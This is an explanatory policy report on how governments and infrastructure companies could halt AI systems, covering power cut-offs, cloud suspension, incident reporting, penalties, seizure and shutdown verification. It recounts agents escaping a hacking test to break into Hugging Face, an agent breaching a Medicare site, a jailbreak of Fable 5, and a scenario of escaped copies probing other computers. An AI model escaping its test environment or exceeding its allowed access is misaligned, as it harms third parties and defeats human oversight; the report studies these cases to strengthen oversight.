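On-site power could make this useless for stopping AI. Batteries typically keep the computers running until diesel generators start, and the generators may have fuel for a day or two. Some newer sites have their own gas turbines and could run for much longer. Utility Dive describes a voluntary programme in the same law, in which customers of 75 megawatts or more either reduce their use or switch to backup generation when a utility asks. Both responses help the grid equally, but a data centre that switches to its generators can keep running AI.

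In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power at once. The grid lost some 1,500 megawatts of demand, and its operators had to act to keep the voltage stable. A utility that disconnected several AI data centres without warning could therefore disturb the grid while the models kept running on backup power.

Senate Bill 6 gives a utility no right to disconnect a data centre because of what its computers are doing, and the law wouldn't apply if the grid had plenty of power. It would still be a useful starting point for a halt, because the utility would have the equipment, a procedure and someone to call. The law also requires large customers to disclose whether they have backup generation for at least half their demand. A shutdown law could build on this disclosure requirement, but it would have to cover the generators as well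 as the grid connection.

### Should the law give these companies a formal role?

Giving infrastructure companies a formal role would provide a second way to shut down an AI system when the developer's own controls fail, as OpenAI's kill switch reportedly did in September 2026, or when thieves are running stolen weights on rented servers. The British amendment on data-centre operators would have made this possible.

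A second route to shutdown could also save time. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, which campaigns for shutdown powers, warns that a company that notices a problem in another company's system could take hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. A cloud company with a clear right to suspend the system could do so without persuading anyone.

Cloud companies already have much of this power, and a law could make them use it more carefully. It could require them to choose the narrowest measure that would work, explain it to the customer and submit it to a quick outside review. Nayara had to go to court to challenge its cut-off.

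Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, would rather prevent emergencies than rely on a kill switch. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'* quotes his comparison with a car, where the emergency brake is there "as a last resort". He wants developers to restrict their agents so that none has more permissions than the person operating it. That would probably reduce the number of halts needed. But his comparison still includes an emergency brake, and Amazon is one of the few companies that could provide one for AI.

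The main argument against giving these companies a formal role is that they are unelected and would gain more control over other people's systems, and many of them have a stake in the result. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and had invested $8 billion in the company by late 2024. It also sells its own Nova models, as TIME's *Why Amazon Web Services CEO Matt Garman Is Playing the Long Game* describes. Microsoft, which also develops models, held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. A cloud company might hesitate to suspend a developer it partly owns, or suspend a competitor too readily.

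Suppose, as before, that society loses 20 units from a missed halt and 1 from a false halt, which puts its threshold for halting at about 5%. If a cloud company would bear 0.25 units of the loss from a false halt, through lost fees and lawsuits, and 0.2 units of the loss from a missed one, it would wait until the danger was 0.25/(0.25 + 0.2), or about 56%, likely. A law that protected it from lawsuits might reduce its loss from a false halt to 0.05 units and its threshold to 20%. But if the company also expected to gain 0.05 units by taking business from the halted developer, it would lose nothing from a false halt and have no selfish reason to wait for evidence.

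These figures are invented, but they show why legal protection should come with conditions. The law could protect a cloud company that isolated a dangerous system for a few hours in good faith, and require a public official's approval for a longer isolation. It could require that approval sooner if the company had invested in the system's developer or competed with it.

A formal role could also make foreign customers more nervous about American cloud companies. Lawfare describes a proposed European law that would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance, with the highest requiring a supply chain free of interference from non-EU countries. European governments already worried about such interference after the June order, and they might move more work to European providers if American ones were legally required to cut customers off.

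### If the cloud company notices first

Suppose one of the two cloud companies in the 02:00 case sees the trouble at 01:40, twenty minutes before the developer does. Its monitors show several thousand of the developer's servers exchanging messages in an unfamiliar pattern and probing other companies' computers. The cloud company can't read the messages, and nobody answers the developer's emergency number.

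The contract probably allows it to suspend the servers, because the probing is a security risk to third parties, but no law requires it to. Switching everything off could destroy evidence held in the servers' memory and cut off a hospital that uses the same model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a company under a halt order to preserve the model's weights and activity records. But that order would go to the developer, and nobody has issued one as of 01:40.

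A better first step would be to leave the affected servers running but block their connections to the internet and to each other. This would contain the copies on those servers whether they were malfunctioning or trying to escape, and engineers could restore the connections in minutes if the alarm was false. A hospital that depended on those servers would still lose service.

If the developer's software is set up to replace servers that stop responding, it could then start new copies at the second cloud company, which doesn't know that anything is wrong. The first cloud company would have to warn the second while still trying to reach the developer. The second would then have to decide, based only on a competitor's warning, whether to cut off one of its largest customers.

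## What governments know when they must decide

A government deciding whether to order a halt usually depends on what others tell it. The developer has the logs, the results of internal tests and the models it has not released. The official who may order a halt sees only what the developer, a victim or a competitor reports. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows things another needs for a decision.

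Officials may not know whether anything has happened, how serious it is, or what damage a halt would do. In the earlier formula for when a halt is worth ordering, these unknowns correspond roughly to the probability that the danger is real, the loss from failing to halt when it is, and the loss from halting when it isn't. Officials who have to guess all three can apply a sensible rule and still make the wrong decision.

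Governments may have intelligence that the developer lacks. Both may be unaware of what a halt would break. For example, a developer can count a customer's requests without knowing that a hospital depends on them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had warnings two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Most dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

- **27 June:** A monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders found that agents in a hacking test were using an internal software store as a message board and a route into the network. Staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
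- **5 July:** After the store crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and blocked the known weaknesses. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents began reaching the internet through a different flaw.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the attack and said it had told law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
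- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.
- **19–20 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and that the address of OpenAI's software store had turned up in its own investigation.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

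American authorities therefore heard about the attack from the victim at least four days before OpenAI knew that it was involved. Some of the company's staff had seen important evidence by then, but the company says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages. Even an official with complete access to those leaders would not have learned much from them.

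It took longer to learn how serious the break-in was. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's account with the developer's. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, 37 days after it made the connection. OpenAI was also unsure what was still running. By 23 July its staff had reported that every workload using that family of models had been shut down, but they later found another version in use and stopped it on 29 July. An official who relied on the first report would have believed for six days that the shutdown was complete.

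### The Medicare breach

Knowledge of the Medicare breach stayed inside OpenAI for much longer. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), an agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

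OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a public address for security tips. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email.

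The prime minister's office therefore learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, at least 29 more before it told Australia, and another nine within the Australian government. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information, so the delay probably did little harm. At a parliamentary hearing in October, the company admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

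### The Fable 5 dispute

In the Fable 5 dispute, both sides knew about the flaw but disagreed about how serious it was. Anthropic says the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state testing body, had helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before its launch on 9 June.

On launch day, AISI's Xander Davies wrote that the institute had developed a jailbreak in a few hours that produced malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of work, the institute could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards very broadly. Anthropic said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, which is consistent with Davies's statement because he claimed only progress towards one.

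On 11 June Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had also found a way around the safeguards. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites a report that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion, but this is uncertain. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says that five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more powerful Mythos model.

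The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had before the 12 June order. Officials said they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the 90-minute deadline came suddenly and nobody had told the company of a national security threat beforehand.

Officials may also have had intelligence that Anthropic lacked. They reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though Financial Express notes that their evidence is unclear. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (James, 2026) describes a more general worry that the models' hacking abilities would reach "people who shouldn't have them". Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company. If the suspicion had a basis, officials were wrong not to share it, because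 Anthropic stored Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks and could have searched those records if told what to look for.

The outcome of the dispute gives some support to Anthropic's view that the flaw was narrow. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the fix was a single filter against the technique Amazon had found, and that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended. But a narrow flaw can still be dangerous until someone fixes it, and Anthropic also agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

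Amazon's conflicting interests make its warning hard to weigh. As Anthropic's investor and cloud provider, it stood to lose from a halt, which makes the warning more credible. But it also competes with Anthropic, and an official with no technical staff would have had trouble deciding which interest mattered more.

The harm a halt could do got less attention than the flaw. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, but that figure doesn't show which of them would be in danger without it. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the company notify affected customers after it receives an order. Officials would then learn from complaints what they had disrupted. Hospitals, utilities and other essential services could instead tell a regulator in advance which models they rely on and how long they can manage without them.

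### When the reporting clock starts

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Governor Newsom's expert panel wants to cut this to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. The AI Kill Switch Act would also allow 15 days, counted from when the company becomes aware of the incident.

The table applies both deadlines to the Hugging Face break-in, counting from four possible starting points. It assumes that the law covers incidents that begin in a test, but the Kill Switch Act may not cover them.

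| If the clock starts on | 48 hours end on | 15 days end on |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June, when staff let the test continue | 29 June | 12 July |
| 5 July, when they found the store compromised | 7 July | 20 July |
| 11 July, when the attack began | 13 July | 26 July |
| 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection | 22 July | 4 August |

Only the last row matches a rule whose deadline runs from discovery. The 15-day deadline would have let OpenAI wait until 4 August, 24 days after the attack began, and the 48-hour deadline until 22 July, 11 days after the attack began. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so neither rule would have produced the information sooner.

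Even if OpenAI had noticed the attack at once, the 48-hour rule would have allowed it to wait until 13 July, the attack's last day, to report it. The agents needed less than 13 hours to go from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several groups of its machines. A reporting deadline measured in days is useful for investigating an attack like this but too long to help stop it.

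Starting the reporting period at an earlier event would have helped much more than shortening the deadline. If OpenAI had been required to report the compromise it found on 5 July within 48 hours, officials would have known about it four days before the attack on Hugging Face. But by then the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own equipment, which many reporting laws would not count as an incident. A rule covering such near misses would catch more of these warnings, but it would also produce a great many reports that lead to no action.

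In the Medicare case, a shorter deadline would have meant that Australia heard sooner, provided that the report went to Australia. Counting from 12 August, the 48-hour limit would have expired on 14 August, 27 days before Australia heard, and the 15-day limit on 27 August, 14 days before. However, the American rules send reports to American officials, who would then have had to pass them on.

The two deadlines could also be combined, with the developer sending a few lines on what it does and doesn't know within 48 hours and a full account within 15 days. Kwon's lesson about partial information supports this, because a company that has to wait until it understands an incident always has a reason to wait longer.

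### Why a company might keep quiet

A power to halt AI can leave governments less informed, because it gives developers more reason to hide incidents. Suppose a developer discovers that its agent has broken into a stranger's server and that nobody else has noticed. If it reports the break-in, it faces a fine of 10 units and a 20% chance of a halt that would cost it 100 units. The expected cost of reporting is therefore 30 units, 20 of which come from the possible halt.

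If the company keeps quiet, there is a 30% chance that somebody finds out. It would then lose the same 30 units as if it had reported the break-in, plus a penalty of 20 for hiding it. The expected loss from silence is therefore 0.3 × 50, or 15, half the loss from reporting. Without the risk of a halt, the expected losses would be almost equal, at 10 for reporting and 9 for silence.

Waiving the fine for prompt disclosure reduces the cost of reporting to 20, which is still more than the 15 that silence costs. If the chance of discovery also rises to 50%, silence costs 25, so the company does better to report. Without the waiver, reporting would cost 30, and the higher chance of discovery would not be enough. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that protection from penalties works best when someone else is likely to uncover the truth.

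Fines for failing to report would have to be large to change a company's behavior. The Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $2 million a day, but a company that earns $10 billion a year from a model would lose about $27 million in revenue for each day the model was off.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 fits this account, though two cases can't prove it. Hugging Face had already called in law enforcement and had the address of OpenAI's software store in its records, so OpenAI probably couldn't have kept the incident quiet, and it went public within about a day. In the Medicare case, where no victim had come forward, OpenAI took at least four weeks. The delay may only reflect the time needed to check billions of runs, and OpenAI did eventually tell Australia.

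The same incentive can discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it went back through old runs. If the reporting deadline is counted from when a company becomes aware of an incident, the company can avoid the duty to report by never reviewing old runs, or by telling staff not to call anything an incident. Regulators could counter this by requiring regular reviews and treating a company as aware of whatever a reasonable review would have found.

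### Making it safer to report

American aviation has had a bargain of this kind since 1976. Pilots report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the Federal Aviation Administration waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Pilots and other aviation workers have filed more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people will use such a system.

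That evidence is weaker for AI developers. A pilot mainly fears the penalty, while a developer may fear the halt much more, and no government can sensibly promise to leave a dangerous model running because its developer was honest. But a government could promise to start with the narrowest measure that would work. In the example, if a narrower order halved the expected cost of a halt, then with the waiver the cost of reporting would fall to 10, compared with 15 for silence, even if the chance of discovery stayed at 30%.

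The Kill Switch Act does only a little of this. It would exempt reports from freedom-of-information requests, which protects a company's secrets, and require the secretary to consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine. But the reports would go to the same secretary who can order a shutdown. Congress could name a different recipient, which would pass only the dangerous cases on to the secretary. Congress may have a chance to do this because Moran, one of the act's sponsors, had introduced a separate bill on incident reporting the month before, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

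### Sources other than the developer's management

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but sits inside the developer, with continuing access to its logs and staff. On 27 June, an embedded evaluator could have questioned the decision to let the test continue without having to explain a delay to a manager. An evaluator who reads the logs would also give officials a second account of events, so they would not all depend on the developer's briefing.

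The closest thing to evidence is METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face break-in, which found a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That left out the warnings of 27 June and 5 July, which are public because OpenAI chose to describe them. Embedded evaluators would be far more useful if the developer could not limit what they examined and they could call the government without the developer's permission.

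Government testing institutes have a better record of finding flaws. AISI broke through some of Fable's safeguards within hours, and CAISI checked the repair. However, developers mostly give institutes models that are close to release. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and only a few of its staff used. An institute would have needed a right to test internal models to have any chance of seeing it.

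Licensed auditors would be slower, but they could do checks that should happen before an emergency, such as whether logs are complete and whether the off switch works. California's panel wants the state to be able to revoke the licence of an auditor who lacks independence or expertise, which would give auditors a reason to resist pressure from the companies that pay them. No such scheme has run long enough for anyone to know whether it works.

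Whistleblower protection helps when someone understands a danger and the company won't report it. It would probably have done little in the Hugging Face case, where the leaders had not understood what their staff had seen. It might have helped after 12 August, when OpenAI's security team knew about the Medicare breach and Australia did not. California's panel would extend protection to contractors and former employees. To help in a case like the Medicare breach, the law would also have to protect people who warn a foreign government.

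Automatic reporting removes a company's choice about whether to report an incident. Monitoring software could alert a government office to incidents such as an agent reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to be offline. There is some reason to think the software would detect them, because OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products, which were switched off in the test, would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. But the developer would still choose what the software looked for, and the number of alerts could be overwhelming. If one run in a million set off an alert, a billion runs would produce a thousand.

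Someone in government would have to read these messages at any hour and know whom to alert. Services Australia had a security centre that operated around the clock, but OpenAI's email sat in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

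## Enforcing an order against an operator that refuses

An official who knows enough to order a halt may find, hours after giving the order, that the system is still running. The operator may be defying the order openly, or keeping the system on while it challenges the order in court. It may have falsely reported a shutdown. It may also be trying to obey and failing, like the developer in the 02:00 case.

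Officials can use penalties to persuade an operator that refuses, but not to restore control to one that has lost it. The threat of prosecution might even delay the response at 02:00, because engineers may call a lawyer before they act. The developer needs help from whoever can still reach the machines, so officials would do better to call the two cloud companies.

An operator that doesn't want to shut down its AI might claim that it can't. Officials could test the claim by offering to have the cloud companies disconnect the servers. An operator that has really lost control has every reason to accept, so a refusal would need a very good explanation.

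A judge should rule quickly on an operator's legal objection, but the operator's system can be off in the meantime. Under the FRONTIER Act, one of the two shutdown bills before the U.S. House of Representatives, a lawsuit would not suspend an order unless the court chose to suspend it. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such provision for court challenges, but federal courts normally follow the same rule.

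The FRONTIER Act also addresses a company that pretends to comply, for example by slightly altering a halted model and running it under a new name. An order would normally cover any version made by modifying the model's weights, and later models trained largely on its outputs.

### Ways to compel an operator

The times in the table are rough estimates. Officials don't have to try the measures in order, and in an emergency they might use several at once.

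| Measure | Who can use it | How long it takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | A government department or the European Commission, where a law provides for it | Weeks or months before the company pays | A rich company can keep running |
| Injunction and contempt | A judge, usually at the government's request | Hours or days for a first order | The court needs people or assets within its reach |
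| Withdrawal of a permit | The agency that issued it | Days | Few AI systems need one |
| Orders to cloud hosts, carriers or utilities | A court or official with power over those companies | Hours or days | Unrelated services may stop too |
| Entry and seizure | Police or federal agents with a warrant or other legal authority | Hours to enter, longer to find the right machines | Legal limits, and a shortage of people who know the equipment |
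| Criminal charges | Prosecutors | Months or years to convict | A conviction doesn't switch anything off |

### What a fine costs a large company

The AI Kill Switch Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow a fine of up to $20 million for each day a company disobeys a shutdown order. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. A company earning at that rate takes in about $192 million a day, so the maximum fine would be roughly a tenth of its revenue.

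That comparison somewhat understates the fine's effect, because running models is expensive. If half the revenue went on computing, the fine would take about a fifth of what was left. It would also exceed the entire revenue from any model that brought in less than $7.3 billion a year. But a company whose main product was at stake could still be better off refusing.

The fine would also be slow, because Homeland Security could impose it only after giving the company notice and a chance to be heard. A company that refused for 30 days might eventually owe $600 million, but the model would have kept running all that time.

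The European Commission can fine a provider that ignores its request to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover for the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $70 billion, that is $2.1 billion, or about 11 days' turnover. The American bill's maximum daily fine would take 105 days to add up to that amount.

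The European fine is therefore more frightening at first, but under the AI Act it doesn't grow with each further day of refusal. The Commission could presumably open a new case, which would take time. The maximum fine is also based on last year's turnover, which favours fast-growing companies. A company with a turnover of $20 billion last year that now earns $192 million a day would face at most $600 million, a little over three days' revenue.

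### Injunctions and contempt of court

A court order can greatly increase the penalty for refusing. Under either House bill, the attorney general could ask a federal court for an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary injunction the same day. A company that ignores it is in contempt of court, and the judge can keep raising the fine or jail the executives responsible until the company obeys.

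In 2023 a federal judge ordered Twitter to pay $50,000 for the first day it failed to hand over data from Donald Trump's account, with the fine doubling each day after that. Twitter complied on the third day and owed $350,000. At that rate, the fine for the thirteenth day alone would have been about $205 million.

If a company still refuses, federal court rules let the judge appoint someone else to carry out the order at the company's expense. An appointed engineer could switch off the model without the government taking over the company. The engineer would need passwords and some knowledge of the system, so the judge might also have to order staff to cooperate.

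Private groups can ask for injunctions too. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* describes a case that four nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against those three companies, Meta and Musk's SpaceX. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models under California's law against unfair competition. A win would let a court punish companies that kept building new models, but would not switch off any already running.

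### How California stopped Uber's cars

California stopped Uber's self-driving cars in 2016 without first winning an argument about what the law meant. Uber launched the cars in San Francisco on 14 December without the permit that 20 other companies had obtained. Within hours, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) threatened legal action (Thanawala, 2016, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*). Uber replied that the permit rule didn't apply because a person had to monitor its cars constantly. Two days later, an Uber executive told reporters that the cars would stay on the road (Fortune, 2016, *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat*).

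After a week of failed talks, the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars on 21 December, giving the narrow reason that they lacked the proper marking for test vehicles. The revocation made the cars illegal to operate on state roads (Reed 2016, *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles*), whether or not Uber was right about the permit. Uber ended the programme that day, though KQED could not tell whether it did so before or after the revocation.

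The DMV had this option because a car needs a registration to be on the road. American law generally doesn't require a licence to run a model, so officials usually have nothing comparable to revoke. A data centre does need some permits, such as those for generator exhaust, but withdrawing one because of what its computers were doing would be improvised, like the June 2026 export order, and just as open to challenge.

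Uber then moved its cars to Arizona, according to Auto Rental News' *Uber Ends Self-Driving Pilot in San Francisco* (2016). A developer with spare computers in another state could move a model much more easily, so a state acting alone might only change where the model ran.

### Going around the operator

When X, Elon Musk's social network, defied Brazil's Supreme Court in 2024, the court made other companies enforce its order. X had refused to block certain accounts and had no legal representative in the country. On 30 August, Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered a national block. Fortune (2024) reported that he gave the telecommunications regulator 24 hours to put it into effect, and gave internet providers, Apple and Google five days. Anyone who reached X through a VPN, software that can disguise a user's location, faced a fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,900) a day.

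Starlink, Musk's satellite internet provider, also refused at first, informally telling the regulator that it would not block X, according to Fortune (2024). Moraes had already frozen Starlink's assets to secure X's unpaid fines. Newser (2024) reported that Starlink agreed on 3 September to block X, while still calling the freeze illegal. Starlink had some reason to complain, since it was being penalized for another company's disobedience, but the freeze probably helped bring about its compliance.

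X became reachable again for a time in September after it updated its app. The court responded with a new fine, reported in JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Court fines X over noncompliance with suspension order* (2024). X eventually met all the court's demands and paid about $5.2 million in fines, and the court let it return on 8 October. The suspension lasted 39 days, according to PPC Land.

Brazil blocked access to X, which had 22 million users there according to Fortune (2024), but X's computers kept running. The same method would keep people in one country from using a dangerous model, but it wouldn't stop copies that were out of control. To stop those copies, officials would have to order the companies hosting the model to disconnect it.

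Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company that operates the model would have to carry out a shutdown order itself. Anadolu Agency reports that Homeland Security would get no access to the company's servers. If the company refused, the government would have to ask a judge to involve the model's hosting provider. The FRONTIER Act is stronger on this point because its orders would also bind a host that knew about the order and kept helping the developer.

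### Entering and seizing a data centre

Police or federal agents could enter a data centre within hours if they had legal authority and engineers who knew which machines to switch off. They would normally need a warrant, but courts make an exception for emergencies such as a burning building. Copies of the AI spreading to other computers might also qualify.

Taking control of the building is harder to justify. Neither House bill provides for it. The Defense Production Act's power to requisition property expired in 1953, and the American laws that still let the government seize a factory are mostly meant to get goods made for the armed forces.

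President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952. A trial judge ordered their return after three weeks, but an appeals court put his order on hold, and the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled against Truman 55 days after the seizure. An unlawful seizure of a data centre could likewise shut down a model for weeks before the centre's owner won in court.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. During the Second World War, the government took over coal mines to end a strike. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld an award of $2,241.26 to one owner for operating losses, even though the company's managers had kept running the mine. The government had also ordered gold mines to close to free their workers and equipment for more useful industries. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the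 Court held that the government owed those owners nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines.

An order to switch off servers looks more like the order to the gold mines, so the government probably wouldn't have to pay for it, but it probably would have to pay for occupying the building. That gives officials a good reason to try an order before a seizure. However, a company that suffers large losses from a mistaken halt may get nothing unless Congress writes compensation into the law.

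British ministers have a more explicit power under the Civil Contingencies Act. They can make emergency regulations that allow property to be requisitioned, confiscated or destroyed, with or without compensation. But the regulations must comply with the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows a government to take property without compensation only in exceptional circumstances.

British owners have less protection against Parliament. In *Burmah Oil v Lord Advocate* (1964), the country's highest court held that the government owed compensation for oil installations that British forces had destroyed in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese. Parliament passed a law the next year to cancel the debt.

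### Criminal charges

The FRONTIER Act would allow up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order or directed someone else to. The AI Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalty, and Britain's emergency regulations can't impose more than three months in prison. A trial would come too late to stop a running model, so criminal penalties serve mainly to deter the executives who decide whether to obey from refusing.

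Anthropic's behaviour in June 2026 suggests that a threat of prosecution can work. The order came with a warning of prosecution under export-control law, which allows up to 20 years in prison. *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections* (Montti, 2026) reported the shutdown less than seven hours after the order arrived. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it.

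The threat may not have been the main reason Anthropic complied. The company called the order a misunderstanding and expected to restore access soon. It also had staff and offices in the United States and a lot to lose from a long fight with the US government. All three companies were able to stop when they chose to, so none of these cases shows what happens when an operator has lost control.

Severe penalties also make it harder to refuse an order that is wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, an executive could face prison for disobeying a provisional order that courts could not yet review except on constitutional grounds. Allowing a judge to review the order within a few days would be a better safeguard than reducing the penalties, since low fines mostly help companies rich enough to pay them.

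### Military, foreign and self-powered operators

Neither House bill could stop a system that the US armed forces ran themselves. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that sell access to others, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A shutdown order would have to come down the chain of command, which should work quickly if the president wants the system stopped.

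If the president wants a military AI system to keep running, outsiders can do little. Congress could refuse to fund the system, but that might take months. Judges are reluctant to interfere with the military. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits that lower courts had placed on the navy's sonar training in order to protect whales.

A court can act against a foreign company that has staff, property or bank accounts in the country, as Starlink did in Brazil. If the company has none, the government can block its service within the country, but stopping its computers depends on the country where they are.

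A utility can't stop a data centre that makes its own electricity by cutting the power. If the site burns gas from a pipeline, officials with the legal power could order the pipeline company to cut the supply. They could also have network carriers disconnect the site, which would contain the model without stopping it. If neither is enough, someone has to go inside. Officials should seek a warrant while they are calling the pipeline company and the carriers, so that they don't lose hours if those measures fail.

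### Checking that the systems have stopped

Even an honest company may be wrong about whether it has stopped a system. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff reported that every workload using a family of models was off, but six days later they found another one running. The AI Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry (data that systems report automatically), an on-site inspection or other forensic work.

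The bill requires verification only after the company confirms that it has obeyed, and it sets no deadline for the check. The secretary could investigate a company that stayed silent, but would not have to. The bill also excuses a minor violation or a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a late form, but a company that had left some copies running might claim the same excuse, so the law should not allow it for shutdown orders.

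Officials can check whether a public service is off by trying to use it, but they can't tell from outside whether the company is still using the model internally. Phil Aronyanu, whose organisation is one of the nonprofits suing the developers, wants government inspections and the authority to halt prohibited work, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*. He thinks restricting public releases would not be enough.

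Electricity use helps show whether a whole data centre has stopped, because idle servers draw much less power than busy ones. It is less useful when the order covers a single model, since the same processors may be running something else. Inspectors would then have to check what was loaded on individual servers.

Inspectors wouldn't have to check every server. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 servers and the operator is still running the halted model on 100 of them. If inspectors choose 300 servers at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100. If the operator has hidden the model on only ten servers, the chance falls to about 26%, and inspectors would need to check around 2,600 servers to bring it back to 95%.

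Random checks work only on servers that inspectors know about. The developer's records of how many copies it started can help inspectors find the rest. If the records show 4,000 copies in the 02:00 case and inspectors have accounted for 3,970, they need to keep looking for the other 30. Even if the totals match, some copies could still be missing, because escaped copies might have made more that the developer never recorded.

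## Halting AI across the states that host it

A developer, its model weights, the data centres that run them and the people who use them can all be in different countries, so an order from one government may leave part of the system running. In the 02:00 case, inspectors looking for the 30 missing copies can enter buildings in country A, but they need the government's permission to enter buildings in country B.

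Governments can try to stop a system across borders in three ways:

- **A worldwide order to the developer.** One government tells the company to stop its model everywhere.
- **Separate orders by hosting states.** Each country with servers running the system gives an order to the data centres on its own territory.
- **A joint halt.** The states agree to stop at the same time, and each one's halt depends on the others'.

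### Where the computers are

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters Epoch knew of, and China about 15%. Epoch's data covered only 10–20% of the world total, and Chinese operators disclose little, so China's real share may well have been higher. Construction since then could also have changed the figures.

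Smaller AI data centres are more widely spread. Researchers at Oxford University counted 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI in 2025. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations rented for AI work.

How many states must cooperate depends on whether the shutdown has to stop the training of new models or the running of existing ones. Training a frontier model takes a huge cluster, so the United States and China could together halt most frontier training. Running one copy of a finished model may take only a few servers, so escaped copies could keep running in a country with a tiny share of the world's computing power.

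### An order that follows the company

Under international law, a state can often make rules for its own companies' conduct abroad, or for foreign conduct that causes harm at home, but it generally can't send officials to enforce them on another state's territory without that state's consent. An international court set out this principle in the *Lotus* case in 1927. A worldwide order to a developer avoids this problem because the company's own engineers can switch off foreign servers remotely.

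When Anthropic responded to the June 2026 export order by switching off both models for everyone, users in Europe and Asia lost access within hours, although their own governments had made no such decision. CEPA, a think tank focused on relations between Europe and the United States, published an essay arguing that the order hurt people who defend computer networks because they had used the models to find and repair flaws.

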